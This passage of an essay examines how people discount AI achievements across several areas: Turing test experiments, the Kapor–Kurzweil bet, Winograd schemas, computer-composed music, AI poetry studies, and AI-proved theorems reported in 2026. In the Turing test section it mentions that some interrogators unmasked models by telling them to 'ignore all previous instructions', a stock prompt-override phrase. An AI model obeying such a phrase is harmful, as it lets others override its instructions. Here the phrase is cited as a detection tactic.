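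To address the complaint that five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new Prolific participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. With the persona prompt, interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA. The Prolific group had judged LLaMa to be the human in 65% of the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, though the drop could be chance. Jones and Bergen did not repeat the longer games with undergraduates, who had been harder to fool.

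The interrogators rarely tested intelligence in the way Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they mostly mentioned style and the flow of the conversation. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable reasons for judging it human, which fits the wrong sum in Turing's example. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is. A language model is more likely to be exposed by knowing too much than by the lack of intelligence that would have exposed a machine in 1950.

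This discounting is unusual because the people doing it had produced the success themselves and based their verdict on what the interrogators did. But these interrogators chose to make small talk, and Turing's rules let them ask anything. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried either. The study didn't require interrogators to be good at the game, and experts or people with money at stake might do better.

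### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

One well-known wager requires much longer interviews than fifteen minutes. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which require three judges to interview the machine and three human rivals for two hours each. The machine must fool at least two of the judges and also do well when the judges rank the candidates by how human they seem.

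The experiments by Jones and Bergen do not meet these terms, and the bet remains open. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) predicted May 2029. Kapor and Kurzweil fixed their rules 23 years before the first strong result, so neither can now change the test to suit himself.

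### Calls to retire the test

One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, writing under the heading *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, argued that it was too early to say AI had passed. In most of the prominent reactions, people accepted that AI had passed, or come close, but denied that it mattered.

On 2 October 2025, the Royal Society held a meeting titled *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025), at which the speakers called for the test's retirement, according to Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that language models "pretty arguably" pass, but called them deeply flawed imitators that exploit the ELIZA effect. Sarah Dillon, a professor at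 Cambridge, said that they only predict sequences, and that passing proves only that they can imitate some of what human minds do. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that Turing's needed a fairly short one. In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, the science writer Philip Ball described the speakers' judgement as fairly unanimous. Experts at a Cambridge conference also called the test outdated and limiting, according to King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* (2025).

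Hall's explanation does not fit the experiment well. The same groups of interrogators identified the human 77% of the time when the rival was ELIZA, so general gullibility cannot explain why most of them chose GPT-4.5 over a real person. Dillon's objection concerns how the models work, so no conversation could answer it. Turing also predicted this reaction in 1948 from anyone who knows how a machine works.

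Some critics were sceptical before any machine was close to passing the test, so they were not changing their minds to deny a machine credit. In 1995 Minsky urged the businessman Hugh Loebner to revoke the "stupid prize" he offered for chatbots in Turing's name, and in 2014 Mols called the test outdated.

Gonçalves replies to six of the complaints. He traces most of them to Weizenbaum, who presented ELIZA as a form of Turing's test and so shifted attention from what machines can learn to how easily people are misled. Gonçalves answers the charge that the test encourages deception by saying that Turing excluded machines built specifically to pass it. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce a result planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the tricks Turing allowed a year later. Applied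 strictly, it might also disqualify a language model with a persona prompt, yet Gonçalves accepts that language models can now pass.

Gonçalves has a stronger reply to Hall's complaint. Turing knew in 1948 that people readily see intelligence in a machine, and he still wanted average people as interrogators. Gonçalves thinks he distrusted experts because they make the opposite mistake and explain the intelligence away. If a machine passed with ordinary people as judges, that would also show that public attitudes had changed, as Turing had separately predicted.

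Others say that the test is a poor benchmark, and that Turing's paper is unserious or contradicts itself. Gonçalves answers that the paper is a thought experiment about the power of digital computers, and that Turing varied the rules to meet particular critics. He adds that McCarthy and Minsky never considered running the test, and that practical contests became common only with Loebner's prize in the 1990s. But Turing seems to have expected somebody to run it. He wrote about recruiting a number of interrogators and compiling statistics, and said that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described".

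A fifth complaint is that making imitation the goal of AI harms society, because machines that can replace workers weaken their bargaining power. Gonçalves replies that factory owners were replacing craftsmen with machines long before Turing, and blames an economy that concentrates the gains. This dispute has little bearing on what passing the test shows about a machine.

Finally, critics say that a pass teaches us nothing about AI. Gonçalves counters with two discoveries, that language models improve markedly once they have enough data and computing power, and that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He asks who, before this happened, would have claimed that using language requires no intelligence. Jefferson and Polanyi had not. However, both discoveries came from building the models, and researchers could have made them without anyone running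 a Turing test.

### The Winograd schema

Well before language models could pass for human, some researchers wanted a test that relied less on judges' opinions. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after Terry Winograd, an early researcher on language understanding. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known pair, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big or too small. "It" refers to the trophy when the word is "big" and to the suitcase when the word is "small".

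People answer without effort, even though the two sentences have identical grammar. To choose correctly, a reader apparently has to know that one thing fits inside another only if it is smaller. Because the sentences are paired, a program that always picks the first noun, or relies only on the words the two sentences share, gets one right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. The test also has no judge, so a program cannot pass by being charming, changing the subject or playing a character.

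For several years the challenge looked as hard as Levesque had hoped. At a competition in New York in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, but the main prize required at least 90%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original 285 examples to 2018, when a system reached 57.1%. A year later a language model called RoBERTa scored 90.1%, about as well as people do. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that it was one of several systems to pass 90% by 2019. All of them were trained on large amounts of text and then on problems of the same kind.

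One objection to such scores is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The original schemas are on a public web page at New York University, so a model trained on web text may have seen them. A high score would then partly measure memory. Any fixed set of published questions has this weakness. A live interrogator can always ask something new, which Jones and Bergen count as one advantage of Turing's format. Contamination probably does not explain the whole rise, since the successful systems also needed practice on other problems.

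A model can also find the answer through a shortcut. One question, quoted in Proudfoot's encyclopedia entry, asks who was defenceless if John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln "because he was defenseless". A program could answer correctly just because "defenceless" tends to appear near mentions of shooting victims. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new problems, to rule out such shortcuts. They trained simple classifiers to guess the answers from statistical patterns in the wording, and threw out the problems that the classifiers solved too easily. On the remaining problems, people scored 94% and the best model scored 79%.

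The gap suggests that shortcuts had inflated scores on the original challenge. Yet WinoGrande also helped end the original's usefulness as a test, because RoBERTa scored 90.1% on it after training on the new problems.

Researchers considered making the challenge harder by asking for explanations as well as answers. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*, providing a list of possible explanations would make the questions even more difficult to write, and free-form explanations would be ambiguous and harder to mark. Someone would have to judge the free-form explanations, which the challenge was largely designed to avoid.

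Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, wrote its history with Kocijan, Marcus and others. They accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that the machines had acquired common sense, and they wrote of sentences that only "seem to require" it. They had better grounds for this than most people who discount a milestone, because anyone could check the lower scores on WinoGrande. That evidence weakened in 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, closing more than half of the gap with people. By then, however, the WinoGrande problems had been public for years and were open to the same suspicion of contamination.

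## Writing poetry and composing music

The Winograd schema let researchers test a machine without asking for anyone's opinion. Nobody has found a way to do that for a poem or a piece of music, so tests of machine art depend heavily on who the judges are and what they know beforehand.

Hofstadter left an unusually full record of how his confidence weakened. *Sounds Like Bach* revisits two forecasts about computer music that he made in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He had predicted that composing programs would not produce new kinds of beauty for a long time. He had also called it "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" to think that a cheap, mass-produced music box might soon write pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written.

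### How David Cope's program composed

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began his composing program in 1981 because he was stuck. According to the Computer History Museum, he had an opera to write and wanted a program that would make suggestions in his own style for him to react against. He could not say what his style was, so he turned to classical composers. His first version followed rules for how several melodic lines should move together. In *Experiments in Musical Intelligence*, Cope recalls that it produced "a kind of vanilla music", correct but lifeless. He then rebuilt the program, known as EMI, to work from a database of real pieces.

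In *Recombinant Music*, Cope compared the new method to a musical dice game by Mozart. Players throw two dice to choose each of 16 bars from 11 alternatives, which allows 11¹⁶, or about 46 quadrillion, different pieces. Mozart wrote those bars to fit together. When Cope randomly shuffled beats from two Mozart sonatas, which were not written that way, he got gibberish.

EMI avoids this by first searching for what Cope called signatures, patterns that recur in a composer's works and help listeners recognise the style. It represents each melody as the number of half steps between successive notes. Two bars of a Mozart sonata become 0, −1, 1, 4, −3, 1 and 0, −1, 1, 3, −2, 1. The bars share fewer than half their notes, but no corresponding numbers differ by more than one, so a program with a tolerance of one half step treats them as versions of the same pattern. The program would miss real signatures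 with too little tolerance and accept patterns that any composer might use with too much. Signatures usually fall near the ends of phrases, and EMI keeps them whole and in place.

The program then labels the remaining fragments by their harmonic function, for example whether they rest on the home chord or on one that leads back to it. To compose, it takes the sequence of functions from a real piece as a template, fills each place with a fragment with the same function, and shifts the fragments up or down in pitch so the melody runs smoothly.

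### Hofstadter's three explanations

In the spring of 1995 Hofstadter came across a mazurka in the style of Chopin by the program EMI and played it at the piano. He had played Chopin's own mazurkas dozens of times. He wrote in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer* that he might not have accepted the piece as a lost work by Chopin, but would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it. It seemed to express something, which shook him because the program had never heard a note or felt an emotion. The next year he told the New York Times that music required a soul, though the mazurka had already given him reason to doubt it.

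Hofstadter summarized EMI's method as "chop up" and "reassemble", and admitted that he would have paid it little attention if he had only read about its design. This fits Turing's remark that we see little intelligence in what we can explain. But Hofstadter heard the music first, and learning how the program worked did not reassure him.

He began to lecture about EMI and usually played his audiences some short pieces by Bach and some of EMI's imitations. About two-thirds of the listeners picked out the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory teachers mistook EMI's mazurka for Chopin's and Chopin's for the computer's. In October 1997 the musician Steve Larson competed against EMI at the University of Oregon. *Undiscovered Bach? No, a Computer Wrote It* (Johnson, 1997) compared the event to Kasparov's match with Deep Blue. A pianist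 played one piece by Bach, one by Larson and one by EMI. The Computer History Museum recounts that the audience chose EMI's piece as the real Bach and thought the computer had written Larson's.

Each of these votes covered only a few pieces, so the result could depend on which pieces the organisers picked. A two-thirds majority for Bach also means that listeners usually heard some difference. But ignorance of music cannot explain the Eastman teachers' mistake.

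In his gloomier moods, Hofstadter considered three explanations: that Chopin, music, or the human mind was much shallower than he had thought. If Chopin was shallow, he might have been only a fluent craftsman, not the deeply feeling artist Hofstadter had loved since childhood. If the mind was shallow, a few chips with no experience of living or dying might produce art as powerful as any in history. Hofstadter had already accepted that chess needs less than he had supposed, but he could not bring himself to accept the same explanation for music. Years later he wrote that he had reached no clear resolution.

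He took a little comfort from the fact that EMI only mimics earlier composers, but he had reason to take more. EMI preserves a composer's signatures, so some of what moved him in the mazurka may have been Chopin's own writing. The program also did not refute his forecast about new kinds of beauty, since Cope had set it to imitate old ones.

In an essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes people discounting GPT-4's "passable poetry" on similar grounds, saying that the model only blends human art it has broken into parts. Cope's answer to such criticism was that all great books recombine the same 26 letters, and most great Western music the same twelve pitches. The comparison is weak because a letter or a pitch has no style of its own, unlike one of Mozart's closing phrases.

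An article in The Independent objected that real composers may break a habit once they notice it. It quoted Igor Stravinsky, who expected that once a computer had quantified his music he would "try to do something different". Cope had changed his own style after hearing too much of the composer György Ligeti in EMI's imitations of his music.

Cope, who built the program, had no doubt that computers were creative, but he denied that creativity was much of a sign of intelligence: "Creativity is simple; consciousness, intelligence, those are hard."

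### ChatGPT and the famous poets

The best-known test of machine poetry is *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. They took five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer and Shakespeare to Walt Whitman, T. S. Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five, regardless of quality.

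In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by a single poet and five AI imitations. They correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or an AI about 46% of the time, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* Over so many judgements, a score below 50% suggests that readers noticed a real difference but misinterpreted it, as interrogators had with GPT-4.5. *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that the five poems least often judged to be human were all written by humans. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" misled the most people. One of them complained that it made no sense and did not come from someone with feelings.

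In the second experiment, Porter and Machery asked 696 other people to rate poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. They told one group that a person had written the poems, told another that an AI had, and told a third nothing. The uninformed group preferred ChatGPT's poems on average. People who believed a poem was by an AI rated it lower than people who believed it was by a human, regardless of who had written it. According to a Nature Asia press release, their ratings were lower on 13 of the 14 qualities.

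Porter and Machery think that readers liked ChatGPT's poems partly because they were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. About 90% of the readers read poetry a few times a year at most, and two-thirds did not know their assigned poet at all, but the more experienced readers did no better.

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts this explanation but objects to the word "indistinguishable". ChatGPT wrote almost everything in regular metre and simple rhyme, and one of its Chaucer imitations copied lines from the *Canterbury Tales*. Davis devised a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule classifies about 88% of the poems correctly, and most of the human poems it gets wrong are Shakespeare's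 sonnets. Davis wrote the rule after seeing the poems, which inflates its accuracy, but it also attributed only 15% of the poems in a large anthology to ChatGPT. The rule shows that the two kinds of poem could be told apart. Davis expects that readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind, but nobody ran that version of the experiment.

Davis doesn't think readers were foolish to prefer a cheery, shallow poem, and suggests that more accessible poets, such as Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker, might have done better against ChatGPT. He also notes that people were bad at judging poetry long before computers wrote it. In 1929 the critic I. A. Richards published students' comments on thirteen poems they had read without being told who wrote them. The students praised what George Orwell later called "completely spurious bombast" by Alfred Noyes, and one had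 no reaction to a sonnet by John Donne "except disgust".

### Readers with literary training

Later studies used newer models and readers who knew more about literature. Two of them compared a model's ordinary output with output that researchers had worked to improve, and in both the results depended on that work.

For *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five native speakers majoring in Korean literature ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Each set held one human poem and two by GPT-5.2, one of them written with guidance on poetic form. A poem earned two points for first place and one for second, so each type of poem could earn at most 80 points from each reader. Human poems averaged 48.8 points, the guided ones 45.0 and the unguided ones 26.2. The small gap between the human and guided poems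 could be chance, though a test with five readers could easily have missed a real difference. The low score for the unguided poems shows that trained readers could still recognise the default style of a model far more advanced than ChatGPT-3.5.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found something similar in prose. They collected passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors from three language models and from writers with master's degrees in creative writing. Then 28 readers with the same training and 516 other college-educated readers compared the passages in pairs, without knowing which were human. When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the quality of the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. The general readers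 leaned toward the AI writing, with an odds ratio of 1.82.

Chakrabarty and colleagues next trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, which removed many of its clichés. They estimated that the trained readers now chose the machine's passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style, and that the general readers chose it even more often. The trained readers had written the human passages, although none judged their own, so any bias probably worked against the machine. Short passages don't show that a model can sustain this quality over a whole book, let alone write the Pulitzer-level books that one public bet on AI requires.

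*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies in which ordinary readers favoured machine writing while literary experts favoured professional writers. In several poetry studies, however, knowledge of literature did not help people to identify the author:

- Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, spent seven months teaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry by criticising its drafts and asking for revisions. Fifty humanities students and graduates then judged six poems each. They labelled 54% of the poems by established poets as human, and 52% of the machine's.
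- In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers who knew English poetry recognised about 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones. The paper elsewhere gives a much higher error rate for the human poems, so its figures need some caution.
- Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, gave GPT-4.5 the openings of Czech poems and asked for one more stanza. Judging these stanzas alongside the real continuations, 126 Czech speakers were right 45.8% of the time. They did worst on contemporary verse, even though the model tended to add rhyme where the poets had used hardly any. Experience with poetry made no difference, but only nine participants had an advanced or professional background.

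Porter and Machery's finding therefore extends to other languages, newer models and many readers with a literary education. It is much less certain to hold for experts reading a model's unimproved output. The trained readers of poetry were mostly students and graduates, and established poets or critics might do better.

### AI music on streaming services

EMI needed Cope to build and feed it, whereas anyone can now type a request into a service such as Suno or Udio and get a finished song. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the streaming company Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 50,000 eleven months earlier. On peak days, they make up more than half of all new music. Yet AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, usually intended to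 collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI music could be less than half a percent of all streams.

These numbers are a poor measure of listeners' taste. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, so listeners rarely come across one by accident. Fraudsters upload thousands of tracks because it is cheap, whether or not anyone wants to hear them.

Blind tests address the question more directly. Deezer (2025) commissioned a survey in which 9,000 people in eight countries heard two AI songs and one real one, and reported that 97% failed to tell which was which. That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because if failing meant getting at least one song wrong, people tossing a coin for each song would have failed 87.5% of the time. The listeners did even worse, which suggests that they had the wrong idea of what AI music sounds like, but three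 songs are too few to say how general the mistake is. Deezer also sells software for detecting AI music, so it benefits when people doubt that they can recognize it themselves. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) offers independent support. Its listeners heard AI songs paired with songs by independent artists, and did no better than guessing when the researchers made the pairs at random.

### Three claims that reports run together

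Forbes titled its article on Porter and Machery's study "People Can't Tell AI From Shakespeare — They Prefer AI's Verse", and the Washington Post began its headline with "ChatGPT is a poet". The two headlines contain three claims: that people cannot tell machine art from human art, that they prefer it, and that it is good. Each can be true without the others. A machine could imitate a dull song so well that nobody would detect the imitation, but nobody would enjoy it either. A reader could also recognise ChatGPT's tidy rhymes at once and still like them.

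The evidence is strongest that people cannot tell machine work from human work, at least when they have had no practice and the machine's work is short. Preference is less stable, because it varies with who people believe the author is. In the Czech study by Marklová and colleagues, readers gave the machine's stanzas an average of 2.0 for liking and the poets' stanzas 1.4. When the same ratings were sorted by who readers thought the author was, supposedly human stanzas averaged 2.3 and supposedly artificial ones 1.0. The study could not show whether readers liked stanzas less because they suspected AI, or suspected AI because they already disliked the stanzas.

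Neither result establishes that the work is good. The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that Turing-style listening tests confuse passing for human with artistic success, and reward imitation over creativity. Tohar and colleagues likewise say that their experiment does not show equal literary value. The best evidence of quality is the trained readers' preference for the passages from the further-trained ChatGPT, since those readers compared quality directly. But those passages imitated someone else's style, as did EMI's mazurkas and ChatGPT's Whitman-style poems. A machine that invented a new style might do badly in most of these tests, so they barely test Hofstadter's forecast about new kinds of beauty.

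### Whether art needs someone who meant it

Some people would accept all of these results and still deny that machines make art that matters. They say art matters because somebody meant it. Hofstadter had always heard pieces of music as "direct soul-to-soul messages", which require a sender. Similarly, someone who treasures a letter of condolence will value it less after learning that a company's software sent it, even though they hadn't misjudged the wording.

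If this is right, readers who rate a poem lower after learning that a machine wrote it are not necessarily prejudiced. They may well be reasonable to find it less moving or less meaningful. The full pattern in Porter and Machery's ratings is harder to defend. Readers rated 14 qualities, including rhythm and sound, which do not depend on the author, and they gave lower ratings for at least 13 of the 14 when told that a machine wrote the poem.

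The argument from intention predates machines' success at writing poetry and music. In 1949 Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and Turing quoted him in the paper that introduced the imitation game. But not everyone shared this view. Richards had already hidden the poets' names to find out what readers made of the words alone. In 1968 the prominent French critic Roland Barthes complained that the popular image of literature was "tyrannically centered on the author", and argued that a text's meaning comes together in the reader. His complaint is also evidence that most people did care about authors. As Marklová and colleagues point out, his description of a text as "a tissue of citations" fits a language model's output well.

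Jefferson could therefore have dismissed EMI and ChatGPT without changing his standard. A critic who had always judged the words alone would be changing standards by bringing in the author now, and would owe an explanation. Lasky, the only living poet in Porter and Machery's study, was consistent in judging poems without regard to their author. She told the Washington Post that if readers enjoyed an AI's poem more than a human's, that was beautiful, and "I don't care who wrote it." The argument about authorship concerns the value of the work, so a person can hold that a poem without an author is worthless and still be impressed that a machine could write it.

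There may also be human intention behind these works. Cope prescribed the form of at least one of EMI's Mozart movements, and he regarded the music of such programs as "just as much ours" as music that people write unaided. Tohar and colleagues criticised drafts for seven months and chose which poems to test, and they suggest that originality in such work lies partly in human steering and selection. Porter and Machery put far less intention into their poems, each of which they got by typing one sentence and accepting the result.

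## Proving new mathematical theorems

A valid proof is still valid if a machine wrote it. People who discount machine mathematics have therefore had to object to something else, such as the choice of theorem or how the machine found the proof. Their objections have changed several times since 1956.

### The Logic Theorist

The proof-finding program that Simon cited in his 1957 speech was the Logic Theorist, which he wrote with Newell and Shaw. It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. To prove that A implies C, it might find a theorem that A implies B and then try to prove that B implies C. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the one Whitehead and Russell had printed. The programmers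 submitted that proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the program as a co-author. The journal declined it on the grounds that a new proof of an elementary theorem was not notable.

This decision was sensible for a journal of logic, because its readers already knew that theorem 2.85 was true, and the new proof was remarkable for how it had been produced. The logician Hao Wang soon raised a harsher objection. In 1958 he wrote a program that proved more than 200 of the book's theorems in a few minutes, using a method guaranteed to settle any statement of that simple kind. Success at a task that such a method can solve is weak evidence of intelligence, even though the Logic Theorist did not use the method.

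### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than a century when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois did so in 1976. They used proof by contradiction. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to check that, for every arrangement, a four-colouring of the rest of the map could be extended to the arrangement after some recolouring, which meant that the smallest map could not contain any of them.

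In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians accept a proof because they can survey it, reading each step and seeing that it follows. No human could survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem, so he concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on something like an experiment. Tymoczko was asking what counts as a proof, not whether the computer was intelligent. The proof was poor evidence of machine intelligence because Appel and Haken devised the argument and the computer worked through the cases they gave it.

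In 2005, Georges Gonthier addressed fears of an error in the proof of the four color theorem by completing a formal proof, in which a program can check every step. People still could not read through and check the whole argument themselves.

### From the Robbins conjecture to the Olympiad

In 1996 a program found a proof that people had failed to find. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations were enough to define it. Two of them say that order and grouping make no difference to x + y, which stands for "x or y". The third uses n for "not":

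n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, worked on the question without success. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave it to his program EQP, which found a proof after searching for about eight days. The theorem was new, and no procedure is guaranteed to solve problems of this kind, so neither the journal's objection nor Wang's applied.

EQP found its proof by combining equations mechanically until it reached the one it needed, which invited the same brute-force objection as Deep Blue's chess a few months later. The proof was short enough to check by hand but gave little idea of why the theorem was true, and the mathematician Louis Kauffman later rewrote it in a notation that people could follow. Few people outside the field cared about Robbins algebras. Even so, the result is a better candidate for Simon's predicted theorem than anything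 that existed in 1994, when he told Stewart that the prediction had come true.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, paired a language model with a program that deduced everything that followed from a geometry diagram. When the program got stuck, the language model suggested an extra point or line, and the program resumed its deductions. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the leading contest for school students. In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander granted that its proofs were novel but objected that they answered only certain questions in one field and were "not really proofs that anyone is interested in". This was fair, since contest problems are written to test students and nobody needs the answers for anything else.

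The full Olympiad has problems from several fields. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of its six problems, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores. The problems were new, so contamination could not explain the result. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains that people were cautious at the time because Olympiad problems are "challenging puzzles with known answers, not open questions". A contestant, unlike someone working on an open problem, can be sure that a fairly short solution exists and that school-level methods will reach it. This was a sound reason not to infer research ability from a contest, but within about a year the machines were no longer limited to such problems.

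### The theorems of 2026

Lean, the program that checked many of this year's proofs, tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results that someone has entered (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Four of the theorems that AI systems proved in the autumn of 2026 had been central open problems in their fields.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure and friction. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it does not. In its proof, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly and is pushed by a smooth outside force reaches infinite speed in a finite time. The institute's rules allow such a force. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released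 a proof, written with heavy use of AI, that the same "blowup" can happen with no outside force.

The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is that a wave cannot stay sharply focused for long, so that on average over a short time it is smoother than at its worst moment. Ripples from a ring-shaped splash, for example, meet in a sharp peak at the centre, but only briefly. In d dimensions, when the wave is measured by the average p-th power of its height, the conjectured gain in smoothness is almost 1/p of a derivative for every p of at least 2d/(d − 1). Mathematicians had proved the full conjecture only for d = 2. OpenAI reported that its models found a general proof on 18 October, and it published the proof on 26 October with a version in Lean. The result also settles several other famous conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, that a set containing a needle pointing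 in every direction must have full dimension, even if its volume is zero. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

VP ≠ VNP is a theorem about how much arithmetic a calculation needs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 matrix, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand operations. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any power of the matrix's size. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI soon followed with another. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, describes the problem as a long-standing warm-up for P versus NP, the best-known question in computer science. P versus NP, which is still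 unsolved, asks whether a computer that can quickly check an answer to a problem can always find one quickly too.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous of the four. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for large enough s and can be extended to the complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This implies a limit on how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the estimate is too high by about 3,100. The hypothesis implies an error of less than about 92,000 at that point, and a similarly tight limit for all larger numbers.

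Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. Alpöge says that he chose the direction of the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

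The theorems of 2026 fulfil Simon's prediction about mathematics as he originally worded it, 59 years after his deadline.

### The dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes before OpenAI announced its proof. Live Science reported in September that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says that his prompts could not have influenced its model. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's press call with its opponents' publication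 of formal proofs that anyone could check.

If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence that machines can find a new approach, but still strong evidence that they can complete one. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, asked what counts as an AI discovery when human research came before it. If earlier research disqualified a discovery, few human discoveries would count either, since mathematicians routinely complete what others began. Mathematicians are expected to say whose method they used, and the two sides are disputing that attribution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credited AI in its headline but "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the summary beneath it.

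### What is left of the earlier objections

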